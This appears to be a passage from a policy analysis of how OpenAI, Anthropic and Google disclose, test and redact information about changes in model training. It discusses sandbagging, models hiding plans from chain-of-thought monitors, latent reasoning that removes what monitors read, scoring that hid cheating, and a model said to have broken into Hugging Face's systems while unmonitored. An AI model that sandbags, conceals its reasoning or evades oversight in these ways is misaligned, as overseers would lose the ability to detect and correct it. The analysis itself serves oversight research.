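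The duty depends heavily on what the earlier report contained. If the March report had not mentioned scorers, Anthropic could make the same change without disclosing it, because there would be no description to deviate from. A company that describes its safety training vaguely can therefore change more of it later without disclosing the change. The duty also covers only measures that reduce risk. It doesn't cover a new method for making a model better at programming, even if that method makes the model's reasoning harder to read and so weakens a measure that is covered.

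A change in training method can also matter as evidence, and Anthropic promises to include, "as appropriate", evidence it considered besides tests. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of the four supporting claims is that the training processes Anthropic used are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a problem. The report discusses this claim for about four pages. Another claim rests on experience with earlier models, which is presumably a better guide when the new models were trained in a similar way. Anthropic has thus accepted in practice that a safety claim based on training needs some account of the training, which the Seoul text left open.

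"Additional relevant factors" is the broadest heading. It covers any other consideration "material to our risk analysis", which can include facts that are not decisive or that count against a release. OpenAI could argue that the programming error that let the scorer penalise admissions of cheating was not decisive. Anthropic would find it harder to leave out such an error, because it makes clean reasoning weaker evidence whatever the company then decides. The main limits are that Anthropic judges for itself what is material, and that Risk Reports deal only with catastrophic risks. A new method that made a model more inclined to flatter users would not qualify unless it was also relevant to one of those risks.

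One passage in the policy mentions the supervision of training itself, under the threshold for automated research, where AI does or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for, among other things, training processes or data that conflict with its published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic would then report noteworthy findings. Readers might learn from these reports that training had departed from the company's intentions, but not that the company had adopted a new method consistent with them. Although the passage begins with "We will", it summarises plans set out elsewhere, chiefly in a safety roadmap whose contents Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

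The policy mentions system cards several times but does not require Anthropic to publish one with every model. It requires a separate public analysis when a released model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, or when an internal model is significantly riskier than those models. The policy may therefore require neither a card nor this analysis for an ordinary upgrade. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

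In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gives "our training methods" as an example of the details it will remove from public versions of its reports, which implies that the complete reports contain them. The company's main justification for the format is that a report published less often than a system card can be more thorough and stay useful for several months. Anthropic expressly promises information about "model training" only to the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who have a say in choosing the company's board and who receive regular briefings.

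### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed much more than disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

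Anthropic cites a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones stop while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to plan for. It still promises to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its efforts to reduce risk at least match theirs.

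In return, version 3.0 gave readers more explanation by adding the roadmap, the Risk Reports and a plan for outside experts to review them. Since 2024, the policy had already required Anthropic to publish key information about the testing and release of its models, without sensitive details (Anthropic, 2026). The predecessor of the Risk Report was a report on the risk of sabotage. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised one for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0.

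Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This claim has some merit. The old policy depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold, which was becoming hard to judge. Anthropic wrote in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Outsiders can do more with an argument spread over many pages than with a subjective yes or no, because they can examine the argument, find its weak points and ask for better evidence.

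The objection is that an explanation is a poor replacement for a promise to stop. Under the old wording, an outsider trying to hold Anthropic to account could begin by asking whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the new wording, the outsider has to assess a long argument that depends partly on how Anthropic trained its models. The company expects to redact training methods, among other things, from what it publishes. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it. A public report without those details therefore omits one of the things he thinks determine the risk.

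The collective action argument could justify almost any level of risk as long as competitors accept the same. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. This makes the argument harder to use casually, though both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

Outside verdicts have been similarly mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first despite its weaker promises to pause, while Zhu found the company's account of version 3.0 incomplete. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company" in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised its bold stands and its safety culture, which he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He also discussed METR's questions about the methodology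 of the Risk Reports. He was judging the whole company, not just the rewrite.

Some of the criticism led to changes. In April, Anthropic corrected two passages in version 3.0 that it acknowledged readers had found unclear. One concerned what it would mean for AI to double the pace of progress, and the other left some doubt about whether the company could still pause when the policy did not require it to. In July, the company also added a requirement to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from a public Risk Report, though it said its previous report had already done so.

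The roadmap is the part of the new system that outsiders can check most easily. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare the result with the promise. One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as effectively as the combined efforts of outside participants in its reward scheme. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and described the comparison it had made. The policy does not require a similar record of training methods, which would let readers compare the methods behind one Risk Report with those behind the next.

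### Google's aim to inform governments

Google's framework resembles the other two in most respects. It defines dangerous levels of ability, called critical capability levels, and sets out how Google will test for them and respond when a model reaches one. Its section on disclosure is much shorter than theirs and is mostly about governments.

If Google finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities, where this will help make frontier AI safer. The information "may include" test results, plans for reducing the risk, and characteristics of the model that are relevant to the danger. A training method could count as one of those characteristics, for example if a new kind of reinforcement learning had made the model unusually good at deceiving its overseers.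 But Google doesn't promise to share anything, and if it does, describing the model is optional and subject to concerns about proprietary information.

The condition will seldom apply to a released model, because under the same framework Google releases a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. A released model should not pose an unmitigated risk unless a safeguard fails or Google has misjudged the risk. The clause is more likely to matter for a model that Google has not yet released, or in the period after such a failure or misjudgment is discovered.

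Google's disclosure clause also misses the case in which information about training would be most useful. Version 3.1 introduced a second, lower set of thresholds, the tracked capability levels. A model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control. Google names chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard it might then apply, and whether that monitoring works depends on how training has treated the chain of thought. But the disclosure clause mentions only critical levels, so it would not apply to a model that reached the stealth level alone, even for disclosure to governments.

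Google makes no promises to the public in its framework. When a model reaches a critical level, the company has to prepare a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. This is roughly what a Risk Report contains, but Google's safety case goes to an internal body, and the company has not promised to publish it. Google also doesn't promise to publish model cards or future versions of the framework, although it has published four versions so far and attached a list of changes to the latest. Of the three companies, only Anthropic explicitly commits to publishing each new version of its framework by the date it takes effect, with a record of the changes.

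Google could fairly answer much of this by saying that the framework deals with severe risks and supplements other policies, so it was not meant to contain everything the company intends to publish. Governments can act on a dangerous discovery, and they can receive details that would help an attacker if published. Google also argues that many safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them, and the clause allows it to consider sharing information with other organisations for that purpose.

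In practice Google publishes more than it has promised. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes results for the framework's capability levels, an account of independent testing and about a page on model training. The gap matters because if Google released its next model without a card, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, critics could cite the Seoul commitments or the law, but not the framework.

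### The wording compared

The table sets out the main promises and how firmly each company has worded them.

| Company | Audience | Content | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public | Scope of testing, results, reasons for release, decisive facts about development | Major deployments | "will" |
| OpenAI | Public | Information about safeguards | Major deployments of models above a High threshold | "will" |
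| OpenAI | Public | Summaries of research on less settled risks | No date | "will", where feasible |
| Anthropic | Public | Risk Report | Every three to six months | "will" |
| Anthropic | Public | Noteworthy changes in safety measures it has described | Generally the next Risk Report | "will", unless it keeps to the description |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Briefings that include model training | Regularly | "will" |
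| Google | Governments | Relevant information | A critical level with unmitigated, material risk | "aim to" |
| Google | Governments | Model characteristics, test results, plans for reducing risk | The same | "may" |
| Google | Other organisations | Unspecified | Unspecified | "may consider" |
| Google | Public | Nothing | None | No promise |

RLSlow, the internal project behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, is a good test of these promises, although it predates all three texts. Under OpenAI's present framework, the company would not have had to publish anything between the project's first convincing results and the release of o1, because it had not yet deployed a model from the project. On release, it would have had to publish test results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it would have had to describe the new training only if the release decision had depended on it. Under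 Anthropic's policy, the public would have learned of such a project early only if a resulting model had been judged significantly riskier than its predecessors, and a model that was only better at mathematics probably would not have been. Google's framework would not have entitled the public to the information before or after the release.

The gap between development and release may now be widening. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's Risk Reports are still due during the pause, and they can cover an unreleased model if the company considers it dangerous enough. If OpenAI held back models in the same way, its promise to publish decisive facts about their development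 would not apply until it deployed them.

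## Which training changes lead to new tests or a new report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all allowed for the possibility that a change in training makes a model more dangerous. They usually respond by testing the model again, but a company that runs every test its framework calls for and finds nothing alarming can keep the results to itself. The public hears about the change only if it also leads to a published report and the company has to mention it there. The companies' early frameworks tied testing partly to the training itself. Testing now depends mostly on what a model can do, so a new training method that doesn't change test scores may not even lead to new tests.

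### Compute multiples and time limits

METR noted in August 2024 that only these three signatories had detailed safety policies before the Seoul summit. All three used effective compute to decide when to repeat their tests. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so training with a method twice as efficient counts as using twice the compute.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) mentions training methods most directly. OpenAI planned to test its models often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It did not define a breakthrough, but the phrase would presumably have covered its own reasoning method. By Pachocki's dating, RLSlow had produced convincing results about six months before the beta appeared.

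Such a breakthrough would have led to tests and been included in a monthly report to the company's safety advisers, leadership and board. Other employees could see these reports, with redactions. OpenAI also planned to have independent auditors check its test results, but it did not promise to publish the reports.

OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented scenarios. In one, staff find a much more effective way to prompt a model. They then forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level for hacking within six months. They alert the advisers on a fast track, and the chief executive agrees to hold back further training until safeguards are ready. Auditors confirm that the safeguards work, but no one in the scenario informs the public.

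In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Each round of tests had to flag any model that could become dangerous before the next round, for example within a sixfold increase in effective compute.

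Anthropic's time limit was originally three months. In October 2024, Anthropic settled on a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

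An example shows how the multiples work. Suppose a company trained its last model with 100 units of compute. It trains the next one with 200 units, using a method that needs only half as much compute for the same performance. With the old method, it would have needed 400 units to produce a model this good, so effective compute has risen fourfold:

2 (more compute) × 2 (more efficient method) = 4

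This increase is well over OpenAI's trigger, exactly at Anthropic's and short of Google's. If the company had changed only the method and kept to 100 units, the increase would have been twofold. That would have fallen just short of even OpenAI's numerical rule, which required more than a doubling, so OpenAI's trigger would have applied only if OpenAI considered the method a major breakthrough.

Effective compute reflects a new method only through its effect on performance. Google calculated it with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. A method that made a model's reasoning unreadable without improving its performance would have a multiplier of 1, so it would not itself raise effective compute. It is also hard to estimate how much extra compute a stage of reinforcement learning is worth, which is presumably why Google and Anthropic added a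 time limit. With a time limit, tests would have followed any change within a few months, whether or not anyone at the company thought the change was important.

### How the early triggers disappeared

None of these rules is in the current frameworks, and the companies have said little about why they removed them.

OpenAI dropped both the compute multiple and the breakthrough trigger in version 2 of its framework, in April 2025. None of the twelve entries in that version's change log mentions the triggers. OpenAI came closest to giving a reason in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". This is a good argument against relying on a compute multiple, which would miss such improvements, but a poor one for dropping the breakthrough trigger, because the advance in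 reasoning was the kind of event that trigger described.

Google's sixfold and three-month rules are also missing from version 3.1 of its framework. The attached list of changes describes the latest revision but gives only the dates of earlier ones.

Anthropic probably removed its rule in the February 2026 rewrite. In the changelog, it explains the move from three months to six but not the later removal, and it refers readers to a separate post for the reasoning behind the rewrite. Its explanation for a change in 2024 may be relevant. Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and a dangerous level of ability because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be, and the same doubt applies to any fixed multiple.

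Anthropic still uses effective compute, but only to explain one of its thresholds. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and the company would consider the pace doubled if a year brought an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has also kept a time limit, but the limit that determined when it tested its models in 2024 now determines when it publishes, with a Risk Report due every three to six months. This is better for outsiders, because they can see whether a report has appeared but could not see whether tests had been run.

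### The current triggers

OpenAI now bases its triggers on deployment. Its framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. (A Safeguards Report is an internal account of the protections on a model and how well they work.) OpenAI gives four examples of these "covered deployments":

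- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out long tasks by itself, that substantially extends what AI can do, including important systems for internal use only;
- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if this makes the existing reports inapplicable;
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

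None of the examples concerns how OpenAI trained the model. The company can also test a checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) during development, but only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the results go to the advisory group in an internal Capabilities Report. OpenAI's promise to inform the public applies to "major deployments", a term it does not define or connect to covered ones. A new frontier model is probably both, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. An internal research agent could be a covered deployment but not a major one, in which case OpenAI would have to test it but would not have to disclose anything publicly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also promises to update its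 reports on models covered by European law if, for example, further post-training materially changes their capabilities.

OpenAI has sometimes told the public more than version 2 requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. However, a test result prompted the announcement, not a change in training. OpenAI has begun rewriting the framework, which may change the triggers again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of the framework as dating from 2023, but OpenAI had already replaced some parts, including the rules on when to test.

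Of the three companies, only Google still ties a check to an event in training. When it completes a post-training run, it carries out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints to find out whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities, or improved materially, since its last full assessment. Google considers general benchmark scores and characteristics such as the model's size and provenance. Provenance might include the training method, but Google does not say so.

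The full assessment tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Google conducts this assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may skip it for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that these gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Adding an entirely new reinforcement learning stage to an old pretrained model would therefore normally produce a new version, not a new model. Google does not promise to publish the results of either kind of assessment.

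Only Anthropic has triggers that lead directly to publication. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises "off-cycle updates", which each analyse a single model. A public release leads to an update only if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, an update is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either through dangerous misalignment or by automating research.

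The difference matters for training methods because a new method can make a model riskier without making it more capable. But the policy sets no deadline for deciding whether the risks are significantly greater, so the company could use a model internally for some time before it decides.

If a change doesn't lead to an off-cycle update, readers have to wait for the next Risk Report to learn about it. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a method the day after that date and published the next report six months after the first, readers could wait about seven months.

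Anthropic no longer lists training events that must lead to new tests. But a Risk Report has to include test results for every model it covers, so in practice the company has to test in order to report.

### A model that stops writing out its reasoning

The differences are clearest in a hypothetical case. Suppose a company's model reasons in a readable chain of thought, and the company's safety argument relies partly on a monitor that reads it. The company then releases a successor that uses latent reasoning and writes out only its answers. The successor scores the same as the earlier model on general benchmarks and on tests for dangerous abilities.

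| Company | Are new tests due? | Is a public report due? | Must it mention the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes for a new frontier model, doubtful for an update | Yes, if the release is a major deployment | Only if the change was decisive for release |
| Google | Full tests for a new model, otherwise a check for capability change | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, as part of the next Risk Report | Yes, in the next Risk Report, but no off-cycle update | Yes, if an earlier report described the monitoring or the change is material to the risk |

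OpenAI would test the successor if it were released as a new frontier model, because every such release is a covered deployment. If OpenAI instead introduced latent reasoning in an update to an existing model, the unchanged scores would be a reason not to run new tests, since the framework's example of an update that needs them is one with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. A monitor with nothing left to read would seem to be such evidence, but the review would be internal.

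OpenAI would publish results for a major deployment, but it would not have to mention the new form of reasoning unless this had been decisive in the decision to release. That is unlikely, because the loss of readable reasoning is an argument against release. For a model above a High threshold, OpenAI also has to publish information about its safeguards. A reader who compared the old and new system cards might find chain-of-thought monitoring missing from the new one, but would have to guess why.

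At Google, whether a change leads to a new assessment depends on how the developers made it. A looped transformer would probably need a new foundational training run, so it would count as a new model and undergo a full assessment before release. If Google produced the latent reasoning by further post-training, the successor would count as a version of the old model. Google would then have to do more only if the change both brought a material gain and undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The change might well undermine those reasons, but the unchanged scores would suggest no material gain. Google could fairly meet that condition by treating the ability to solve problems without written steps as a meaningful new capability.

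Google also periodically reassesses the risk of misalignment in models that have reached its stealth and situational awareness level. The reassessment may consider Google's defences against these models, so it should cover the loss of the monitor. Google does not say how often it reassesses them.

Anthropic would not have to publish an off-cycle update on the release, because the successor is no more capable than its predecessor, but it would have to cover the model in the next Risk Report. If the previous report had described chain-of-thought monitoring as a safety measure, Anthropic would have to report that the monitoring had ended. Otherwise, it would have to mention the change only if it judged it material to the risk.

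The answer could be different if Anthropic kept the successor for internal use. If it gave the model broad access to the company's code and could no longer check the model's reasoning, it might conclude that the risk of sabotage was significantly greater than for any model it had publicly analysed. It would then have 30 days to publish an analysis. Under the present policies, this is the only case in which any of the three companies would have to publish something about such a model promptly and before release.

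Under the early triggers, OpenAI might have called latent reasoning a major algorithmic breakthrough, and the time limits at Google and Anthropic would have led to tests within three or six months. But those tests would mostly have measured the same dangerous abilities again and found them unchanged. None of the early triggers required companies to tell the public about the change.

### Whether method is only a proxy for capability

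The companies can defend their present approach by arguing that risk depends on what a model can do. Reordering the stages of training doesn't by itself give a model the ability to help someone make a pathogen. If a new method does make a model more dangerous, tests for dangerous abilities should detect that. Developers also change their methods constantly, and requiring a full round of tests each time would recreate the problem Anthropic had with its three-month interval. On this view, compute and method were rough proxies for dangerous abilities, and a company that can test for those abilities directly no longer needs the proxies.

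This is right about most changes in training, but it fails for methods that weaken the tests. Suppose testers ask a model to find security flaws and it finds few. It may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Testers can look for signs of sandbagging when the model writes out its reasoning, but with latent reasoning they have much less evidence beyond the low score. A company that used this score to decide whether the new method called for closer testing would be relying on a measurement that the method had made less trustworthy.

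OpenAI lists sandbagging as a risk that it is still researching. It suggests that testers could find ways to draw out the model's full ability, or assume that its ability matches a cautious upper estimate. Either would help, but testers would first need some reason to suspect sandbagging.

The companies consider more than capability when they assess risk. Google also considers a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's trigger for internal models refers to risk directly. Training can change how a model behaves while its test scores stay about the same, as happened with GPT-4's RLHF.

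One way to repair the defence is to count the ability to escape oversight as a dangerous capability in itself, as Google's stealth level does. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, and a model that can reliably avoid detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring, meets part of the description of the middle tier. These definitions suit a model that has learned to keep its plans out of readable text. They fit latent reasoning less well, because in that case the developers, rather than the model, have removed the text that the monitor used to read.

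Triggers based on capability also depend on someone estimating a model's capability correctly, often before the tests are complete. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI has since required new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, and the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

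This rule is still based on capability, but it applies during training, before a release. Classifiers of this kind don't need readable text, so they might keep working after a move to latent reasoning. But human reviewers would find the alerts harder to check because they couldn't read the model's reasoning to see what caused them.

A company could keep its capability triggers and add a narrow one for training changes that affect the evidence. The new trigger would cover changes in what the scorer can see, decisions to reward or penalise the chain of thought, and moves to reasoning that people cannot read. Most training changes would not qualify, so it would add only a modest amount of testing. The closest existing rule is Anthropic's duty to report noteworthy changes in its safety measures.

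## What companies may withhold, and who sees the withheld parts

A company that has to publish a report can remove the training method from it before publication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to withhold commercial secrets, and none of their frameworks requires them to weigh a secret against the public's interest in it. Outside evaluators sometimes see much more than the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a large amount of internal data but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative before publication.

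### The grounds for withholding

Anthropic says it may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with laws and contracts, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from people who could misuse it, and protect individuals' privacy. It says it may also redact for other reasons. The intellectual property it lists includes "technical details of our models and training methodologies", which could cover almost any useful description of how it trains a model.

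Anthropic also says it will aim to minimize redactions. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". For example, a reader might see only the label "intellectual property" where Anthropic has removed part of a passage on training.

OpenAI's framework covers this in one sentence, which allows the company to redact or summarise its disclosures about results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Summarising is more worrying than redacting, because a summary doesn't show where anything is missing. OpenAI could reduce a page about what a scorer saw during training to a remark that it had trained the model to reason safely, and readers would have no sign that the page had existed. Since the sentence mentions only results and safeguards, it arguably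 doesn't apply to OpenAI's promise to publish decisive facts about a model's development, but OpenAI would probably read it more broadly.

Google, whose framework promises the public nothing, makes even its optional sharing with governments subject to concerns about proprietary and sensitive information.

| Document | Does it name training methods? | Must the company weigh the public's interest? | Must the company disclose that it withheld something? |
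|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | Yes, for commercial secrets | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | No, though it aims to minimise redactions | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | No | No, though a redaction has to be "necessary" | No |
| Google's framework | No | No | No |

Only the Seoul text requires companies to weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit to the public, which matters most for small facts that are important for safety. Suppose a company's scorer penalised any chain of thought that mentioned cheating. Competitors would gain little from knowing this, but readers would learn that the absence of cheating in the model's reasoning is weak evidence of honesty. The company should publish this fact under the Seoul test, but Anthropic's wording would let it withhold the fact simply because it is a detail of the training. All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, so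 they are committed to this test anyway, but each applies it to its own disclosures.

### Why a company might keep its training secret

Companies have cited competition as a reason for withholding training details since OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Finding a new training method can take years of research and a lot of computing power, and a competitor who reads a good description can copy it with much less of both. Sometimes even a vague description would help competitors. If OpenAI had announced in 2023 that its RLSlow project was working, without explaining how, other companies would probably have moved researchers onto reinforcement learning sooner. So level 2 and occasionally level 1 disclosures can be commercially valuable too.

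Anthropic also told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar defence from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for carrying out its policy. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The argument about speeding up other developers is serious if rapid progress is itself dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive believes, because a published method would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

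Anthropic has motives to redact information both to slow the field and to protect its profits, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted text which one led to a particular redaction.

Companies also want to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. The risk of distillation is a reason to withhold long extracts from a model's reasoning, although a competitor would need far more of them than any safety report contains. It is a poor reason to withhold a description of the training method, because a few sentences about what a scorer could see are useless as training data.

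Cotra (September 2026) argued against secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In her view, the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature to give auditors much to verify yet. For instance, companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that evaluators should publish as much of the basis for their conclusions as they can.

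She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it on their own systems. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than the companies from fast progress, could help set the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Cotra's first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's argument about acceleration. Cotra says competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because law and custom make private exchanges difficult. She often meets researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle alignment training or monitoring, but find too little detail to be useful. A fuller account would help them make their models safer, and perhaps also more capable sooner. Which effect is larger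 depends on the fact disclosed. Disclosing the number of training updates and the mixture of tasks would mostly help a competitor catch up, while disclosing whether a scorer could read the chain of thought would mostly help people interpret safety tests. A company that had to weigh each fact separately would publish more of the facts that help people interpret safety tests.

Cotra accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but thought them acceptable if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation. He also recommended that Congress obtain the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

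Brinsa is more concerned about delay. He argues that when AI models help to build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an advance inside a company and its disclosure. This weakens the case for a common compromise, publishing a method once it has lost its commercial value, because by then the company may have used it to train several more models.

### How Anthropic's outside review works

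Anthropic tries to resolve the conflict by showing the withheld material to people who can evaluate it but must keep it confidential. It shares each final Risk Report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular security clearance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report along with internal comments on it. Authorities may also receive some information in legally required confidential filings.

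Anthropic may have narrowed its employees' access to unredacted reports this year. Williams and Freund described the February version of its policy as giving these reports to all regular-clearance staff in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research group GovAI. OpenAI promises its employees even less, a summary on request, and may limit that when information is highly sensitive.

Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for evaluating the overall risk, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree". The responsible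 scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. Employees who have read the full text can object if they think the public version meets it and nobody has acknowledged this.

The two conditions still apply to outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports at the research threshold. The policy's overview of what Anthropic will do at that threshold lists the review without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, the overview only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

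The definition of "significantly redacted" suits training methods. A company could redact hundreds of engineering details without affecting a reader's view of the risk, and no review would be needed. But if Anthropic argued that a model had no reason to hide its plans, and redacted the fact that a scorer had read the model's chain of thought during one stage of training, that single omission might be enough to require one.

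Anthropic sets fairly strict rules for choosing reviewers. They need experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so a group whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI companies would not qualify. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust has to approve the choice.

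Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic may remove from the reviewers' copy only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and it expects to do this rarely. It expressly rules out withholding something from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak. But it may divide the report among several reviewers according to their expertise, so a specialist in biological weapons might never see the part on training.

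Anthropic asks the reviewers for a public commentary within 30 days. They have to assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and say whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether any redaction is material to a disagreement with the company, and whether the redactions fairly balance the company's needs against the public's. Anthropic does not require itself to weigh those needs against each other when it decides what to redact.

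The reviewers must not reveal confidential information, which includes intellectual property and details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. In the case of the scorer that read the chain of thought, they could write that a redacted fact about training led them to disagree with the company's conclusion about hidden plans. Readers would not learn the fact, but they would know not to rely on the company's argument. For many purposes that is almost as useful as a level 3 disclosure.

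Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports but thought the conditions for mandatory review were narrow and the bar for a "highly capable" model was very high. They wrote that Anthropic still decided what to redact and would in effect be assessing its own work. Anthropic says it is treating such reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

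OpenAI doesn't promise to let anyone outside the company review its redactions. In its framework, it promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence.

### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

OpenAI has given evaluators information that its framework does not require it to share. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped to show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

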